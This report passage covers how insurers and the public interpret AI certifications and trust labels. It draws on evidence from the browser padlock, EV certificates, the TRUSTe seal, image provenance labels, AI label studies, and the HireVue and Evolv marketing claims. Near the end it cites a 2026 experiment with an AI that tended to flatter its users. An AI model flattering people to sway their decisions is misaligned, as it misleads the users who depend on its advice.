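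The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI models aren't fit for underwriting because they measure performance on fixed tasks instead of failure, Global Reinsurance reported. An article in Insurance Thought Leadership says underwriters need a measurement that predicts how often losses occur, how large they are, and how they add up across many customers. Its author had not seen anyone publicly demonstrate such a measurement.

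Signed test results could still be useful in policies like Munich Re's, where the measurement itself triggers the payment. If a policy paid whenever a chatbot's toxicity rate rose above 5% on an agreed test, a record like the Cambridge one would be good evidence for the claim, and neither side would need to estimate *h*.

### Short loss records and shared models

An insurer needs many customers to find out whether a certificate predicts claims. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies make a claim each year, but only 1% of certified ones. With 100 companies in each group, the insurer would expect two claims from the uncertified group and one from the certified group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 2,300 companies in each group for a year. A smaller insurer could collect data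 for five years, but by then its customers would have replaced their models several times.

The size of claims is just as hard to predict. The AI-related losses Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion instead of data.

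Allen recommends a shared, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports. With enough shared data, insurers could test a certificate's effectiveness much sooner than any of them could alone. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, sponsored Allen's paper. The paper also recommends such verifiers, but the case for pooling data doesn't depend on that recommendation.

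More data would not remove the risk that companies using the same model will all have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about $10 million in claims, and the chance of more than $20 million is well under 1%. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the losses come from a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each year and affects every company when it does. Claims still average $10 million a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have no claims and the other has $1 billion.

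Certificates don't help much here. If all 1,000 companies passed the same test and the test missed the flaw, all 1,000 certificates are valid but none reveals the flaw. In the Insurance Business article *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock adds that developers who chase the same benchmark scores may make their models more alike, so even customers of different developers could suffer similar failures.

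An insurer can limit its losses from any one model by capping its total cover for customers who use it. To do this, it must know which models each customer uses, including those built into other suppliers' software. Signed provenance records could supply much of this information, provided that developers who run models on their own servers agree to sign a statement of which version each customer receives.

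## How the public reads seals and labels

An insurer can compare certificates with its claims records, but members of the public usually see only a small symbol and have a second or two to decide what it means. The best evidence of how they interpret such symbols comes from the padlock that web browsers used to show beside a site's address.

### The browser padlock

The padlock meant that the connection to the site was encrypted and that a certificate linked the site's key to the domain name in the address bar. It did not show who owned the domain or what they intended. A criminal could register a domain resembling a bank's and get a free certificate for it, and victims would then see a padlock while sending the criminal their passwords.

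*It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google, reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users. Just 11% thought the browser's padlock meant only a secure connection. Another 59% expected a secure connection and other protection, and 30% expected only other protection, such as against phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). About half thought the padlock meant that entering data on the site was safe. In a survey described by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 people thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

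The Google researchers also showed people a picture of an unfamiliar web shop, with or without the padlock. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it. This is good evidence that the padlock affects what people say they would do, though people probably pay more attention to icons in a survey than when they are shopping.

The researchers then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to buy rose from 17% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues welcome this reassurance because the shop was legitimate. But Chrome would show the same panel for a fraudulent shop with an encrypted connection. So a precise, true sentence beside a website's green tick may mislead people almost as much as the tick itself, unless the website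 also states what nobody checked.

Phishing sites gradually adopted encryption too. APWG, an industry group that tracks online fraud, reported that 83% of phishing sites used it in the first quarter of 2021 and 82% in the second (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021*, 2021; *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021*, 2021). By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome users loaded on Windows were encrypted. These figures count different things in different years, but they allow a rough estimate using Bayes' rule. If one unfamiliar site in 100 was a phishing site, seeing a padlock lowered the chance that a site was phishing from 1% to about 0.9%.

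In May 2023, Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings symbol from that September. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes the Chrome team's reasons: encryption had become normal, only 11% of people understood the icon, and the misunderstanding was "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites displayed the padlock. Chrome would still warn users about unencrypted sites.

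The change could hurt honest shops for a while. In the Google survey, only 53% of people who saw the new symbol would probably have continued with their order.

### A company name in the address bar

Some websites paid for a stronger credential, an extended-validation (EV) certificate. Before issuing one, a certificate company spent days or weeks confirming which legal entity owned the site, and browsers then displayed that entity's name beside the address. Users were supposed to notice if a fake PayPal site lacked the words "PayPal, Inc."

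*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Google hid the company name for a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of browsers.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details | 55.5% | 55.9% |
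| Closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and Thompson and colleagues suspect some of those clicks were accidental because the company name made the button larger. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one clearly lost visits when the browser stopped showing its company name. The experiment can't rule out subtler reactions, such as choosing a throwaway password, but it is much stronger evidence than a survey because users didn't know they were deciding whether to trust a site.

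In a separate survey, the researchers put the wrong country code beside the company's name on a login page. At most 8% of American respondents and 5% of British respondents in any group mentioned anything odd.

People can read too much into a security symbol they see and fail to notice when one is gone. For signed AI records, the second mistake matters as much as the first. If a company removes the signature from a bad test result, or never signed it, the public probably won't notice.

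### TRUSTe and adverse selection

The padlock was equally available to everyone, but companies had to apply and pay for a seal from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. This affected which companies had one.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's list of members with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated tests entered a different email address into each form to see how much junk mail followed. They also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware. Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a smaller privacy seal linked to the Better Business Bureau.

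| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

The odds that a site was untrustworthy were more than twice as high if it had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have taken the seal as a reason for suspicion.

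Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it suits worst. A famous shop gains little from a seal, but a site that makes its money from junk mail gains a lot by looking respectable. TRUSTe's seal was easy to get because TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments, and the companies it certified paid its fees. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and seems to have avoided the problem, although three bad sites are too few to be sure. Its thoroughness also limited the scheme, which had issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

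Certified sites still did worse when Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. This check addressed the possibility that TRUSTe's members simply ran more complicated sites, with more features that could fail a test. The problem also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. If visitors are slow to learn of this decline, they may keep trusting the seal because of its early, reputable members, and later members can exploit that trust.

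Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was approved. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that, of four bad members Edelman had named, two were no longer in the programme and a third was on the list only because of a database error.

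TRUSTe had a point about the scope of its rules, which covered what a site disclosed about personal data and what choices it offered. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman's figures are therefore weak evidence that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, but much better evidence that the seal didn't mean what visitors thought it did, because visitors cared about junk mail and spyware.

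Later events cast doubt on the narrow claim as well. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-examinations more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. During those years, even a visitor who had read TRUSTe's rules carefully could have trusted a seal on a site that TRUSTe had not recently checked. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order forbade it to misrepresent its certification process and required it to pay $200,000 (FTC 2015).

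### Labels on images and news

Unlike website seals, provenance labels apply to a single picture or video, and people can easily confuse where a picture came from with whether it is true. Content Credentials, an industry format for signed image histories, can show which camera took a photograph and any later edits. An unedited photograph of an earlier flood would still have a valid history if someone posted it as a picture of this morning's flood.

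In a 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social-media feed with histories of this kind. The histories often made people doubt deceptive posts, especially when a history revealed that somebody had combined several images. But when the history was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest posts. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the history with that of the picture. This could be a common problem, because ordinary editing and uploading can damage or remove a history even when nobody intends to deceive.

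Labels that disclose the use of AI have a similar effect. In 2024 Altay and Gilardi found that American and British readers rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though the label described only their origin. This happened whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them.

Readers can also draw false conclusions from a missing label. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines that had none. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked those and found no problem. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clearer that unmarked headlines hadn't been checked. The study tested fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, so the result may not fully apply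 to images or AI systems. But it suggests that a public list of chatbots should mark untested ones as untested instead of leaving the space blank.

Labels also have to be accurate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that users easily lost trust when the system mislabelled pictures.

### Labels for AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to test seals for AI systems. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, chosen to match the population by age and sex. They used an existing Swiss label, which a company can earn by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

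Each person in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

| | Before | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
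| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These increases are moderate, and the study's design may exaggerate them. Participants gave both ratings in one sitting, before and after reading a description of the label, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to see. The study had no comparison group that read about something else.

A bigger limitation is that Scharowski and colleagues tested one label on imaginary systems whose quality never varied, so their results can't show whether people would trust a good certified system more than a bad one. Their interviews give some reason to worry. Participants noted that the label didn't measure accuracy, and some feared it could lead to "blind trust". One of its reliability criteria concerns keeping the service running, which a diagnostic tool could meet while giving wrong diagnoses.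 Only two of the 12 interviewees thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected from its name. In the survey, 71% said they would be more likely to accept a labelled AI's decision, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

Other studies found much smaller effects. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group got an automated adviser with no information about checks, a second got one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it considered customers' preferences, and a fourth got a certified human adviser. The researchers expected a certificate to raise trust and a proof to raise it further. Neither had much effect except on how well people felt they understood the adviser.

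The median investment was 30% higher with the proven adviser, which might mean that people act on a proof without reporting more trust. But the abstract gives the medians as €65,000 and €50,000 out of a sum of €10,000, so at least one of these three figures is wrong. News that an investment had succeeded or failed changed people's trust far more than any certificate or proof did, although a single investment is weak evidence about an adviser.

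Even the researchers slightly overstated what their proof would show. In their example, it would show that the adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a customer who dislikes risk. They write that a system which passes such a check "can be employed in real world safely", but the proof wouldn't show that the portfolio was any good or that the bank's fees were fair.

Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which certification labels for AI had no effect on trust. One suggested explanation is that a label helps a system people doubt but adds nothing once trust passes a tipping point. This fits the Swiss survey, in which the increase was larger for high-stakes uses, which people trusted less to begin with. The issuer's credibility also matters. The Swiss interviewees wanted an independent body to award the label, while people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap*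 (2025) were divided between self-certification and outside certification.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that people's trust doesn't always depend on quality. In its experiment, people trusted an AI search engine's answers more when they came with links and citations, even when those references were wrong or invented. Like a certificate, a citation signals that somebody could check the claim, and many readers seem satisfied with that signal.

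Stated trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them, with one of three warning labels or none. The two stronger warnings made people rate the AI as slightly less trustworthy and objective (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations), but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A study that measures only trust ratings could overestimate a label's effect on behaviour.

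### How HireVue and Evolv described their tests

Companies often write the sentence that the public reads, and they can widen a narrow finding without changing a word of the original report.

HireVue sells software that scores job interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The announcement quoted the audit's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the audit examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that the audit left out the products that had drawn most of the criticism, including facial analysis and predictions of employees' performance.

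In HireVue's defence, the quoted words came from the audit, and the company announced at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis. A digital signature on the audit report would have confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but it wouldn't have helped a job applicant who took an assessment the audit didn't cover and assumed that "assessments" meant all of them.

Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, claimed that a British government security agency had tested its technology. The agency told the BBC that it didn't do that kind of testing. Evolv then changed its wording to say that an independent company, Metrix NDT, had validated the scanner against the agency's specifications. Metrix confirmed that it had tested the scanner, but said it was not correct to say it had "validated" the product.

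In an earlier American test, a university centre on stadium security published a favourable summary of how Evolv's scanner performed, while the fuller private report recorded that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. That is a reasonable concern for a security product, but a school that relied on the summary when it bought the scanner had no way to learn about the missed knives.

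In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the case was about past marketing language and that the agency had not challenged the technology's basic effectiveness.

Signed records would have helped more with Evolv than with HireVue. If Metrix had signed a statement such as "we ran these tests, with these results, and did not validate the product", anyone could have compared it with the advertisement. For the American test, buyers would also have needed a public log entry showing that a fuller report existed.

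### Lay readers and cryptographic evidence about AI

No published study appears to have tested how ordinary people understand cryptographic evidence about an AI system, such as a hardware-signed test score or a proof that a filter ran. Jin and colleagues published warnings about their guardrail proof but didn't test how users would understand it.

The padlock is the closest comparison, because it also summarised a narrow cryptographic check in one symbol that most people misunderstood. But people had seen the padlock on many pages over many years, and the browser, not the website, displayed it. A badge for a signed AI test would be new, and the company being judged would probably display it on its own page, where a dishonest company could fake it by pasting in a picture. The extended-validation experiment and the study of automated advisers suggest that many people would ignore an unfamiliar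 credential, while the Swiss survey suggests that people who have just read an explanation of a label would give it some weight.

These findings are compatible if a badge's effect depends on whether people notice it. Few people might notice a new badge on the 2.4% result, so its effect might be small at first. If the badge became as familiar as the padlock, many more people might look for it, and most of them could misread it. A small effect in an early trial would therefore be weak evidence that the badge was harmless.

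An experiment that compares reactions to signed and unsigned results could also vary the result, to test whether people's trust depends on what the evidence shows. Some participants would see a toxicity rate of 2.4% and others 24%, and all would then choose a chatbot for a child. Sensible readers would avoid the 24% chatbot whether or not its record was signed, and a signature should make them more confident in avoiding it. If the signature instead made participants more willing to choose that chatbot, they would be mistaking proof that a bad result is genuine for a recommendation.
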